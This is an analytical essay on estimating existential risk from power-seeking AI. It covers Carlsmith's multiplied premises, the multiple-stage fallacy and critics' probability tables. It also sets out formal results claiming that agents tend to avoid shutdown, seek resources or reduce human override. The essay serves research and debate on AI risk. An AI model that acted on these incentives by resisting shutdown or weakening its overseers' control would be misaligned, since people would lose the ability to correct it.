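Carlsmith's 5% estimate is the product of six conditional probabilities. His critics agree that such probabilities should be multiplied, but think people who multiply a long list of them usually get too low a number, whatever the subject. If the critics are right, his estimate may depend as much on the length of his list as on anything about AI. The dispute also matters for instrumental convergence, because one doubtful premise weakens some arguments much more than others.

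### What length and correlation do to a product

If six premises each have a conditional probability of 90%, the conclusion has a probability of 53%. This falls to 26% if each premise has 80%, and to less than 2% if each has 50%. These results are correct if the inputs are. But giving 90% to each of six claims about the future of AI feels reckless, and a cautious person may lower each figure a little without noticing how much this lowers the probability of the conclusion.

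Suppose a forecaster gives a premise 65%, and a colleague then splits it into two premises that together mean the same thing. The two new probabilities should still multiply to 65%, so if they are equal, each should be about 81%. A forecaster who considers each half separately and gives each 70% will get 49% for the same claim.

Ignoring a common cause can lead to a larger error. Imagine that the world is either "hard" or "easy", with equal chances, and that each of two premises has a 90% chance of being true in a hard world and a 10% chance in an easy one. Each premise has a 50% chance overall, so someone who multiplies those two figures gets 25%. The true figure is

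½ × (0.9 × 0.9) + ½ × (0.1 × 0.1) = 41%.

The multiplication rule gives the same answer if we use conditional probabilities. If the first premise is true, there is a 90% chance that the world is hard, so the conditional probability of the second premise is 82%, and 50% × 82% is 41%. With six premises like these, multiplying the unconditional probabilities gives 1.6%, but the correct figure is about 27%.

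Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, so he isn't making this mistake in principle. But he has to judge what would happen next in a world where several alarming things have already happened, and it is easy to keep picturing the world as it is now.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky named this group of errors the "multiple-stage fallacy" in March 2016. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver's estimate, from the previous August, that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave him a 50% chance at each. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had got through four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of getting through the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

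Yudkowsky thinks people who reason in stages tend to make three mistakes. They don't change their minds enough when they imagine the earlier stages succeeding. They overlook other ways of reaching the outcome. And they prefer middling probabilities, so a skeptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages. To match the markets, a forecaster would have needed to give Trump something like 90% and 80% for the last two stages, which would have sounded overconfident.

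Trump's success doesn't prove that 2% was a bad estimate, since unlikely things sometimes happen. A later wiki article, *Multiple stage fallacy*, says that Silver's low starting figure might have been reasonable and that his error was more likely in the later stages. He could have given Trump 75% for the last two stages together and still reached 2% by giving the first four a combined chance of about 2.7%.

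Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman, who had used about 30 probabilities to estimate whether cryonics (freezing people's bodies after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional, and that he had considered only one route because he thought it was far more likely than the others. He wanted to see more examples of how well the method worked before anyone called it a fallacy. One participant in the discussion recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, had used the method all the time.

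Another commenter explained why conditioning is still hard. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that a person's freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, that might be because cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make revival more likely. Kaufman would have had to trace effects like this through his whole list. Breaking a forecast into stages isn't a fallacy in itself, but people who do it can easily underestimate how much success at one stage should raise their estimate for the next.

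### Soares's reply to Carlsmith

Carlsmith knew about this criticism and included a three-premise version of his argument in an appendix. He assigns 65% to Timelines, 35% to Alignment Difficulty, and 20% to the third premise, that the misaligned systems people deploy will disempower humanity on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe. The product is again about 5%. He lowers Alignment Difficulty from 40% to 35% because this version doesn't assume strong incentives to build APS systems, and he thinks fewer misaligned systems would look attractive to deploy without those incentives.

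If length alone were lowering his estimate, we might expect the shorter version to give a higher figure. But this is a weak test, because he had already spent a long time thinking in terms of six premises and deliberately tried to keep his numbers consistent. He admits that the exercise therefore does little to remove the bias.

Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, gives the same three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%. When he tried the six-premise version, he got 69%. The two totals should have been closer, and he takes the gap as a sign that the longer list had some effect even on him.

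Soares also points out that someone who tries to seem reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up giving the conclusion a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Soares worries that Carlsmith's numbers mostly reflect this habit.

But the habit can't explain the gap between 5% and 77%, since both men multiplied probabilities for the same three premises. Soares is much more confident that alignment will be too hard to achieve in time. He compares hoping it will be easy with a programmer hoping new code will have no bugs. He also doubts that people would learn much from early disasters. Carlsmith puts more weight on optimistic possibilities throughout, such as slower progress and more chances to correct mistakes.

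Soares's most useful criticism is about the link between two of the six premises. He thinks that few AI systems would be capable of a trillion dollars of damage but incapable of killing everyone. If so, the probability of Disempowerment given High-Impact Failures should be much higher than 40%. Carlsmith was sympathetic and said he had been considering changing that number. Raising it to 80% would double his overall estimate to about 10%.

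### Survival as the outcome that needs many things to go right

Carlsmith's argument for catastrophe needs all six premises to be true, so one false premise is enough to avoid the catastrophe he describes. Soares thinks this may be backwards, because survival may require several things to go right. In his illustration, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and researchers who take the problem seriously and handle it competently. If someone gives these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, multiplying them leaves only a 22.5% chance of survival, although none of the three numbers looks especially pessimistic.

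Carlsmith had also restated his argument positively, as a list of ways to avoid catastrophe, and this version gives about a 95% chance of survival. It doesn't answer Soares, because it still assumes that any one item on the list is enough.

Carlsmith replies that the new argument depends on whether humanity needs all three conditions. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. Suppose humanity is sure to survive if all three conditions hold and has a 30% chance otherwise. Its overall chance is then 22.5% + 77.5% × 30%, or about 46%, which is about twice Soares's 22.5%.

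Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, made a related complaint. He compares the future of AI to a strategy board game, in which players look for positions from which they are likely to win. To be safe, humanity has to reach a state in which no company or government will deploy an AI system that disempowers people. Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask whether a particular group of systems will disempower people, and readers may forget how many other companies or governments could deploy such systems later. If a safe state is hard to reach, very high probabilities for the premises may be justified, even if they sound overconfident.

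Carlsmith agreed that such a state was important but didn't want to estimate the chance of a good future in general, which also depends on human misuse of AI and on dangers unrelated to AI. Multiplying many premises doesn't necessarily give a low probability, since Lifland's own probabilities for the six premises multiply to 30%.

### When multiplication is appropriate

Carlsmith's main defense is that some outcomes do require many things to happen. He gives the example of someone who wins the lottery and soon afterwards gets struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Anyone who estimated the probability of this directly, without considering its parts, would probably set it too high. Similarly, one premise of a short argument can contain several unstated assumptions. The person making an argument has to find out how conjunctive it is and divide it accordingly.

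He also recommends making a suspected common cause its own premise. In the invented example above, we would first ask whether the world is hard, and then estimate everything else separately for each answer. For AI, he suggests that the common cause might be very rapid progress, the general incompetence of governments and companies, or Yudkowsky being right about the whole subject. But he sees no obvious reason why the date when APS systems become feasible would be closely tied to how easy they are to align.

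Carlsmith accepts that the product of his premises' probabilities is only a lower bound. It leaves out, for example, cases where somebody accidentally releases a dangerous system or builds one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. He doubts that such cases make up most of the risk from power-seeking AI, because nearly every story about that risk involves large-scale damage and a loss of human control.

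I think he is right about that, and that using three or more separate premises is reasonable. But his critics are also right that we should trust the later probabilities less than the earlier ones, because estimating them requires him to imagine a world further from our own. Silver's mistake is a useful warning. Someone who now regards Timelines and Incentives as settled could replace both numbers with 100% and get about 10% from Carlsmith's remaining figures. They should also ask whether whatever made those two premises true changes the probabilities of the other four.

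### The dispute since 2025

The debate started again after Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and put the risk of extinction or disempowerment from misaligned AI at 2.6%. He listed five ways humanity might escape, each conditional on the earlier ones failing.

| Way of escaping | Chance that it works |
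|---|---|
| People never build superintelligent agents. | 10% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough. | 70% |
| Better alignment methods solve the problem. | 70% |
| Near misses lead people to shut the systems down. | 60% |
| The systems turn out to be unable to defeat humanity. | 20% |

The risk is the product of the five chances of failure: 90% × 30% × 30% × 40% × 80%. The blogger knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and argued that he wasn't committing it, because he had explicitly assumed that the earlier stages had failed.

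Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied that saying so isn't enough. He accuses the blogger of all three errors Yudkowsky describes, including leaving out other routes to disaster. For example, a single rogue system might defeat humanity even if most systems were aligned, or people might gradually lose control without a takeover. The blogger estimated the risk from misuse of AI separately, at 8%, but Harms thinks it belongs in any estimate of the total risk from building superintelligence.

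Harms also objects to judging each stage by a vague sense of what is normal. Suppose we give humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years. That seems cautious for a year like 2093, about which we know almost nothing, but it implies a 63% chance of disaster over the century. So a long list of stages can raise the estimated chance of disaster as well as lower it, depending on whether survival or disaster requires every stage to go a certain way.

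The blogger's estimate looks weakest in its two 70% figures. If ordinary training failed to make AI systems safe, one likely explanation would be that alignment is hard, which would also make the better methods less likely to work. Lowering their chance of success from 70% to 40% doubles the total risk to about 5%. But Harms would still need evidence for the lower number, because the charge of a fallacy doesn't establish what the number should be.

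### AI survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from an argument with only two premises. AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The three philosophers then ask how people might survive, and describe four main ways:

- **Technical plateau.** Scientific obstacles stop AI systems from becoming powerful enough.
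- **Cultural plateau.** People ban the research that would make them powerful enough.
- **Alignment.** Extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals don't lead them to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight.** Some systems do have that aim, but people reliably detect and disable them.

In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), Vredenburgh describes this as reversing the usual approach, since it assumes destruction and then looks for ways out. Skeptics have to explain which way out they expect and why, instead of just calling the disaster speculative. Each way out has its own difficulties. For example, a ban has to last even though every country would gain by breaking it, and small failures of oversight add up over thousands of years.

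The calculation changes less, because destruction still requires all four protections to fail and its probability is still a product. If each protection has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 6.25%. At 10% each the risk is about 66%, and at 90% each it is one in 10,000. Cappelen and colleagues consider the last figure unreasonably optimistic and argue for a risk of at least 5%. Someone who gives an 80% chance that at least one of the two plateaus works must give at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight works if both plateaus fail, to keep the risk at 5% or below.

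The figure isn't directly comparable with Carlsmith's because it covers thousands of years instead of the period to 2070. It also excludes futures in which AI systems rule but people keep considerable freedom in their own lives, which Carlsmith's Disempowerment premise could include.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, shows how much the answer depends on the choice of protections. People would probably use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, and those overseers would have to be aligned, so if alignment fails, that kind of oversight fails too. Grossi therefore lowers the chance of successful oversight from 50% to 25%, which raises the risk from 6.25% to about 9.4%. But adding a fifth protection for "other survival stories", also at 50%, would halve the original figure to about 3.1%. If that fifth item contained four separate stories, each at 50%, the risk would fall to about 0.4%.

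These changes come from refining the list, not from new evidence about AI. Grossi concludes that nobody has a sensible way to put a number on the unknown stories. That seems a little too strong, because we can often judge whether a list covers most of the likely possibilities. But the difficulty of doing so is a good reason not to treat 50% as a neutral starting point.

In another commentary, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that a list of ways to survive gives an upper bound on the risk, since it probably leaves some out. For the same reason, a list of steps to catastrophe such as Carlsmith's gives a lower bound. Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle, but doubt that their own list of ways to survive leaves out much. If you list all the obvious reasons why a friend might skip your party, they say, it would be odd if the friend stayed away for some other reason. The comparison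 favors their view, because people have much more experience of parties than of superintelligent AI. The accuracy of Dung's two bounds also depends on the probabilities used to calculate them.

### Whether convergence predicts destructive conflict

Cappelen and colleagues give instrumental convergence as one of several reasons to doubt that alignment will succeed. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc objects, much as Thorstad does, that instrumental convergence is far too weak to predict destructive conflict. Countries have goals that bring them into conflict with people, yet we don't usually infer that they will destroy humanity. Svarc thinks the argument needs a claim he calls Instrumental Power Risk: for a wide range of plausible goals, an AI system's best chance of getting what it wants overall is to pursue power even if this destroys humanity.

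This is close to Thorstad's Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which Cappelen and colleagues don't try to defend. They reply that they were only rejecting the confident view that alignment has a 90% chance of success, not claiming to prove that it would fail. For that purpose, instrumental convergence only has to lower the figure by a few percentage points. They suggest estimating the reduction in three steps: how likely an AI system is to seek power and self-preservation, how likely people are to treat it very badly, and how likely a catastrophe is if both happen. If these probabilities were 50%, 40% and 20%, their product would be 4%.

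Whether four percentage points matter depends on how likely alignment would otherwise be to succeed. If it would have a 90% chance, subtracting four points raises the risk of failure from 10% to 14%, an increase of two-fifths. If it would have a 50% chance, the risk rises from 50% to 54%, an increase of less than a tenth. So a weak form of instrumental convergence makes the most difference to people who are otherwise optimistic about alignment. Pessimists rely on it less, but they need some other reason for expecting alignment to fail.

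Cappelen and colleagues answer the comparison with countries by noting that countries deter one another, while people might be unable to deter a vastly more powerful AI system. This is a reason to think a conflict would go badly for people, but Svarc could accept it and still ask why an AI system would want to destroy them.

### How much a weaker premise lowers the risk

These differences in structure determine how much it matters if Thorstad or Svarc is right. Suppose their objections persuade someone to halve the probability of a premise that depends on instrumental convergence. In a simple chain like Carlsmith's, a risk of 5% falls to 2.5%.

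Now add a separate 6% risk of catastrophe that doesn't depend on AI systems seeking power, such as a gradual handover of control. If the two risks are independent, the total is

1 − (0.95 × 0.94) = 10.7%.

Halving the first risk lowers the total only to 8.4%, because the objection does nothing to the second.

A common cause has the opposite effect. In the example with hard and easy worlds, suppose someone halves the probability of the first premise from 50% to 25% because they now think an easy world is more likely. They should then lower the probability of the second premise too, and the probability that both are true falls by more than half, from 41% to 16%.

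The same objections have a very different effect on Soares's version of survival. Suppose they halve someone's doubt that alignment is fairly easy, so that its probability rises from 75% to 87.5%. Humanity still needs enough time and competent researchers, so its chance of survival rises only from 22.5% to about 26%.

| Structure of the argument | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
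| One chain of premises | 5% | 2.5% |
| The same chain and a separate 6% route | 10.7% | 8.4% |
| Two premises with a common cause | 41% | 16% |
| Survival that needs three conditions | 77.5% | 73.8% |

Two people could therefore agree on how far Thorstad's objections weaken the case for power-seeking and still disagree about whether those objections are a reason to think AI much safer. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's chain would halve their estimate of the risk he describes, while someone who thinks humanity needs several unlikely things to go right would hardly change theirs.

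## How strong a tendency the mathematical results support

How much someone should lower the probability of a power-seeking premise depends on how strong the tendency is to begin with, and informal arguments rarely quantify it. Mathematical work might do better, because a proof requires explicit definitions of "power" and "most goals".

### Two rooms and a shutdown state

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) proves the best-known theorems. They concern a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves among a fixed set of states and gets a reward in each. A list of rewards, one for each state, represents the agent's goal. The agent is optimal, meaning it always collects as much reward as possible.

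In the main example, the agent starts at a point with three exits. One leads to a shutdown state, which it can never leave. The other two lead to a left room and a right room, and it can't return from either. The right room has two states beyond its entrance, and the agent can stay in whichever it prefers. The left room also has two, but the agent can stay in only one of them. To keep collecting the reward in the other, it has to move back and forth.

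Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run. If it shuts down, it gets whatever reward the shutdown state happens to carry, which is 1/2 on average. In the right room it can choose the better of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. The left room comes in between, at 7/12. Turner and colleagues define power as this kind of average:

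Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of [V*(s) − R(s)].

Here V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, R(s) is the reward in s, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the agent's patience. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward the agent gets regardless of what it does next. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

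These averages depend on which goals go into them. If every goal rewarded only being shut down, the shutdown state would have the most power. To prove their theorems, Turner and colleagues therefore take any goal, list every way of reassigning its rewards among the states, and count how many of these versions favor each action. They say that "most" goals favor one action over another if at least as many versions favor the first as favor the second, whichever goal they start from.

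For example, a reward of 1 can be placed on any one of the eight states, with 0 on the rest. Shutting down is best for one of these eight placements, and entering a room is best for four. In the other three, the reward is at the starting point or the entrance to a room, where the agent can't stay, so its actions don't affect its long-run average reward.

The general proof works by pairing goals. If a goal makes shutdown best, the shutdown state must have a high reward. Swapping that reward with the reward for a state in the right room gives a new goal that makes the right room best. So the goals that favor shutdown can't outnumber the others, and their share shrinks as the agent has more states where it could settle. In Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost reaches a single "game over" state, while a player who escapes can still reach thousands of others. Most ways of assigning rewards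 to those states therefore favor escaping, even though few resemble the game's real scoring.

The tendency to avoid shutdown depends on how much the agent values later rewards. If the rewards were random, an agent that cared only about its next reward would be as likely to choose shutdown as either room.

### From avoiding shutdown to taking resources

Seeking power, in Turner and colleagues' sense, includes keeping options open, which can be very mild behavior. They suggest that an optimal robot crossing a room with a vase in it would tend not to break the vase immediately, because breaking it would leave the robot with fewer options.

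They only conjecture that patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also say they don't yet formally understand "if, when, or why" power-seeking in their sense would disempower other agents.

Even in the model, most goals can favor a less powerful position. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The first action is best for only a third of goals, because for the rest, going to the more powerful state is a detour.

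An earlier model, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, does cover taking resources. It divides the universe into regions and lets an agent move resources between them (Thorstad 2024, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*). The agent prefers to drain a region it is indifferent to if the resources would be worth more to it elsewhere. But applying this result to a region where people live assumes that the agent doesn't care about them, which is the point in dispute.

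### Thorstad's challenges

Thorstad objects that a theorem about shutdown supports the wrong premise. The theorem would help explain why people couldn't just switch off an AI system that was already trying to disempower humanity, but it doesn't explain why the system would try to do so.

This is a good objection to using the theorem to support Disempowerment. The theorem is more relevant to Alignment Difficulty, since even a little resistance to shutdown during use can make a system fail Carlsmith's standard. But refusing to be switched off falls short of taking control of the world.

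The result may also be easy to reverse. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but can never leave. Each of these states is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 990 states and there are only ten others where the agent could settle, the state with the highest reward will be in Dreamland for 99% of the ways of assigning rewards. By the same counting argument, most agents would choose to enter Dreamland.

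A defender could accept this, but then developers could avoid the danger by building a Dreamland for their systems. Or the defender could reply that a sophisticated agent would see all 990 states as much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but a defender who makes it gives up the counting argument, because if 990 kinds of sheep-counting amount to one option, we also need a reason to treat a thousand ways of staying switched on as a thousand options.

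Dreamland is more useful as an objection to the mathematics, because it shows that the result depends on how we divide the world into states. It wouldn't necessarily work as a safety measure, since a real system would need electricity to count sheep and might want to protect its supply.

Thorstad's most important challenge is that an agent acts on the goal it has, so the existence of many rearranged versions of that goal is little evidence of what it will do. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a goal that favors robbery, but he could not easily have ended up with that goal.

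A defender of the argument has to show that training could easily have given an AI system one of the rearranged goals. Turner and colleagues don't model training, and they acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice. Thorstad adds that a result that assumes nothing about the designers shows at most that the designers should use some judgment.

### Goals that are compatible with training

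In May 2023, Turner added a note to his early post on these results, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it technically correct but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He thought the post gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that tendencies similar to those of optimal agents appear in many kinds of decision-making, including some far from optimal, as long as the decision-maker is "retargetable". Roughly, this means that changing its goal can easily redirect its choices toward the larger set of options.

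Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, used this result to extend the argument to trained agents. Different goals can produce the same behavior in training, as in Carlsmith's maze example. In the game CoinRun, an agent rewarded for reaching a coin at the end of each level still ran to the end after researchers moved the coin.

Krakovna and Kramar assume that training leaves the agent with a goal chosen at random from all those compatible with its behavior in training. The agent then finds itself in a new situation where it can shut down or continue. Training never reached any of the states ahead of it, so reassigning their rewards gives another goal that is compatible with training, and the pairing argument works again. If the agent could keep returning to any of n states, then at least

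n/(n + 1)

of the compatible goals favor avoiding shutdown, leaving out ties. This is half of them if n is 1, 90% if n is 9 and 99.9% if n is 999.

These percentages depend heavily on the assumptions, so they may not be the forecast that the power-seeking argument needs. The agent has to be patient and to have learned a goal. Rewards can't be negative, so continuing never lowers the agent's total reward, and the agent can collect the reward for shutting down only once. An agent that received a small negative reward for every hour of operation might prefer to shut down.

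The assumption that nothing from training can come up again matters even more, because it removes any influence training might have had on what the agent wants in the new situation. Krakovna and Kramar list all of these assumptions as simplifications they would like later work to relax.

The agent's mistake in CoinRun was to run to the end of the level, which is a natural way to get the task wrong and very unlike a random choice from all the goals that fit its training. So we can't read 99.9%, which is a share of possible goals, as the chance that a real system would resist being switched off.

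### Gallow's randomly drawn desires

Even if AI systems did have random goals, they might not seek power. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow supposes that we know nothing about what a superintelligent agent called Sia wants. Gallow treats the strength of her desire for each possible way the world could go as an independent random number, with the same average for each, and asks what she would choose if she were perfectly rational.

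Sia's desires can be about how something happens as well as the result. If she wants to calculate digits of pi, for example, she might dislike taking time away from that to seize more computers. When she makes a single choice between two options, with no choices after it, she is equally likely to prefer either one.

With three or more options, she is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. The expected value of an option is an average over its possible outcomes, and averages vary less than single numbers do. If the value of each outcome is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the expected value of an option whose outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on has standard deviation

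σ × √(p₁² + p₂² + …).

The spread in an option's expected utility is σ for a certain outcome, 0.71σ for a coin flip between two outcomes and 0.5σ for an even chance of any of four. The option with the largest spread is the most likely to be the best and also the most likely to be the worst. In Gallow's illustration, three options have chances of about 38%, 33% and 29% of being chosen. These match the chances for a certain outcome, a coin flip and a four-way lottery, respectively.

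An agent with no bias would choose each of the three options a third of the time, so the effect is small. It is also limited, because Gallow proves that each of n options has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen. With three options, each has at least a 25% chance, so none can have more than a 50% chance.

The bias toward keeping options open can be much larger. Suppose a game offers Sia a different prize each day for 100 days, and ends when she takes one. If she is equally likely to prefer any of the prizes, she has a 99% chance of waiting on the first day. She is similarly biased toward keeping her current desires. In a simple case where changing them would commit her to one of two prizes, she keeps them about two times in three.

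Gallow doubts that the bias toward options is dangerous mainly because of what it favors. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Other things being equal, the bias makes her more likely to play, because playing could lead to more choices, so it isn't a bias toward survival. A world without people might also give her fewer choices, since other agents tend to force decisions on her.

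Gallow also distinguishes being more likely to do something from being likely to do it. Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to say either. Similarly, Sia could be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, and still be unlikely to exterminate humanity. It's also unclear whether exterminating humanity would leave less to chance, since people's response would be hard to predict. Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

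This is a strong reply to anyone who argues that catastrophe follows from our ignorance of an AI system's goals. It is much weaker evidence that real systems would be safe, because real goals have more structure than independent random numbers. A system that wants to make money will value nearly all futures in which it has more money, and resources could be useful to it far more often than to Sia.

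### What Tarsney's results can predict

Tarsney also assumes near-total ignorance about an agent's goals, but finds more truth in the thesis. He defines an agent as having more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for different outcomes. If one option lets an agent do everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the option extends what the agent can do in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and would accept at least some small risk to get it.

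With a little idealization, survival includes everything death offers, because a living agent can do nothing and so get the same results as a dead one. Tarsney's results don't contradict Gallow, because they don't apply to the roulette game, where neither option includes everything the other offers.

In most real choices, gaining one ability means giving up another. Tarsney proves that no ranking of every possible position by power could predict what agents with random goals would tend to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Option A lets an agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise the probability of any one to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each.

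| Agent | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent wants protection from the one bad outcome, and the second wants the best chance of the one good outcome. We can't say which option gives more useful power without knowing something about the agent's goals.

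This difficulty mostly disappears for an agent that could gain near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would be attractive whatever the agent wanted, unless it already expected to do very well or would have to sacrifice a great deal in the attempt. These exceptions correspond to terms in the takeover inequality. In a world with many powerful agents, where nobody has a realistic chance of such control, Tarsney thinks the usefulness of power may be little help in predicting how AI systems will behave.

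A person can have near-absolute power without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any one of them could get any topping by suggesting it. Each has absolute power over the pizza without taking any from the others. Power becomes at least partly competitive when people want different things and won't defer to each other.

Tarsney mostly doesn't calculate how strong the tendency is. He remarks that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be plenty to worry about. He would most like to know how likely such an agent is to seek power when it would probably fail and failure would be very bad for it.

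### An incentive without a size

More recent work has the same gap. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that people's ability to override an AI system lowers its chance of achieving almost any goal, provided that the system regards the goal as settled and sees no value in being corrected. Such a system therefore has a reason to make an override less likely. This argument doesn't depend on drawing goals at random, so Gallow's calculations don't refute it. But Clark concedes to Gallow that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction".

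To see why the size matters, suppose a system values achieving its goal at 100 points, and there is a 1% chance that people will override it and leave it with nothing. Removing that chance gains the system one point on average, so a plan that loses more than a point elsewhere isn't worthwhile. Clark notes that a well-behaved system gives people little reason to override it, which makes the incentive to prevent an override close to zero. The risk of hardware failure gives a system the same kind of incentive.

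Clark also tested whether AI models could work out the argument themselves. He gave eight models from different developers the premises in abstract form and asked each ten times what followed. In more than half of their answers, six of the models reached the full conclusion, including that the agent has a reason to make intervention less likely or less effective. This suggests that current models can recognize the incentive when asked about it, but, as Clark says, it isn't evidence about their goals.

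### Which of Thorstad's claims each result reaches

The table covers Thorstad's two weaker claims, about what is useful and what agents would pursue.

| Result | Goal Realization | Goal Pursuit |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Yes, for keeping options open | For optimal agents, if we count rearranged goals equally |
| Krakovna and Kramar | Yes, for avoiding shutdown | For trained agents, if they learn random compatible goals |
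| Gallow | Plausible for some subgoals | Only as biases, and not toward power in general |
| Tarsney | Yes, for power | When one option clearly gives more power, especially near-absolute power |
| Clark | Yes, for weakening human override | No |

None of these results establishes Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Tarsney's comes closest, because an agent with near-absolute power would be able to disempower humanity. To forecast catastrophe, we would also need evidence that such power will be within reach, that AI systems will expect to do much worse without it, and that training will leave them with goals that conflict with ours.

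## How risk estimates move when the power-seeking premises weaken

The theorems don't establish how likely AI systems are to seek power, so any estimate relies on judgment. Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to give their own probabilities for the six premises in Carlsmith's report. Twelve of them made their reviews public, including four philosophers (Levinstein, Tarsney, Thorstad and Wallace) and two forecasters (Kokotajlo and Lifland). The two anonymous reviewers are a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist.

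| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment Difficulty | High-Impact Failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | – | – | – | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
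| Carlsmith (2021) | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous academic | over 99% | 50% | – | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.001% |
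| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Soares used the three-premise version, so most of his row is blank. The stated totals don't always equal the product of the premise probabilities. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to about 44%, but his overall estimate is 65%. He was one of the reviewers who worried that multiplying many stages gives too low an answer.

Thorstad's total is more than 200,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's. His 0.1% for Alignment Difficulty accounts for a factor of 400, and his 0.5% for Disempowerment accounts for another factor of 80. With Carlsmith's 40% for Alignment Difficulty and no other changes, his total would still have been below 0.01%. So even the reviewer best known for doubting instrumental convergence reached his low total partly by doubting that any disempowerment would be permanent.

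Thorstad's later objections to the arguments for instrumental convergence don't justify a probability as low as 0.1%, because an unproven claim can still be fairly likely.

### The superforecasters

Open Philanthropy also paid the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 to have "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions, review the report. Twenty-one of them wrote reviews. They made their first forecasts alone, then questioned one another's views on a shared platform and revised their numbers. These were the medians in May 2023:

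| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Superforecasters' running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 58% | 42% |
| High-Impact Failures | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 0.2% |

When asked directly for the probability that all six premises are true, the superforecasters gave a median of 1%, about five times the product of their median estimates for each premise. This gap can arise even if every forecaster is consistent, because the product of the medians can differ from the median of each person's product. Suppose three forecasters give a pair of premises 90% and 20%, 20% and 90%, and 20% and 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, so the product of the medians is 4%. But two of the three forecasters put the conclusion at 18%, so the median for the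 conclusion is 18%.

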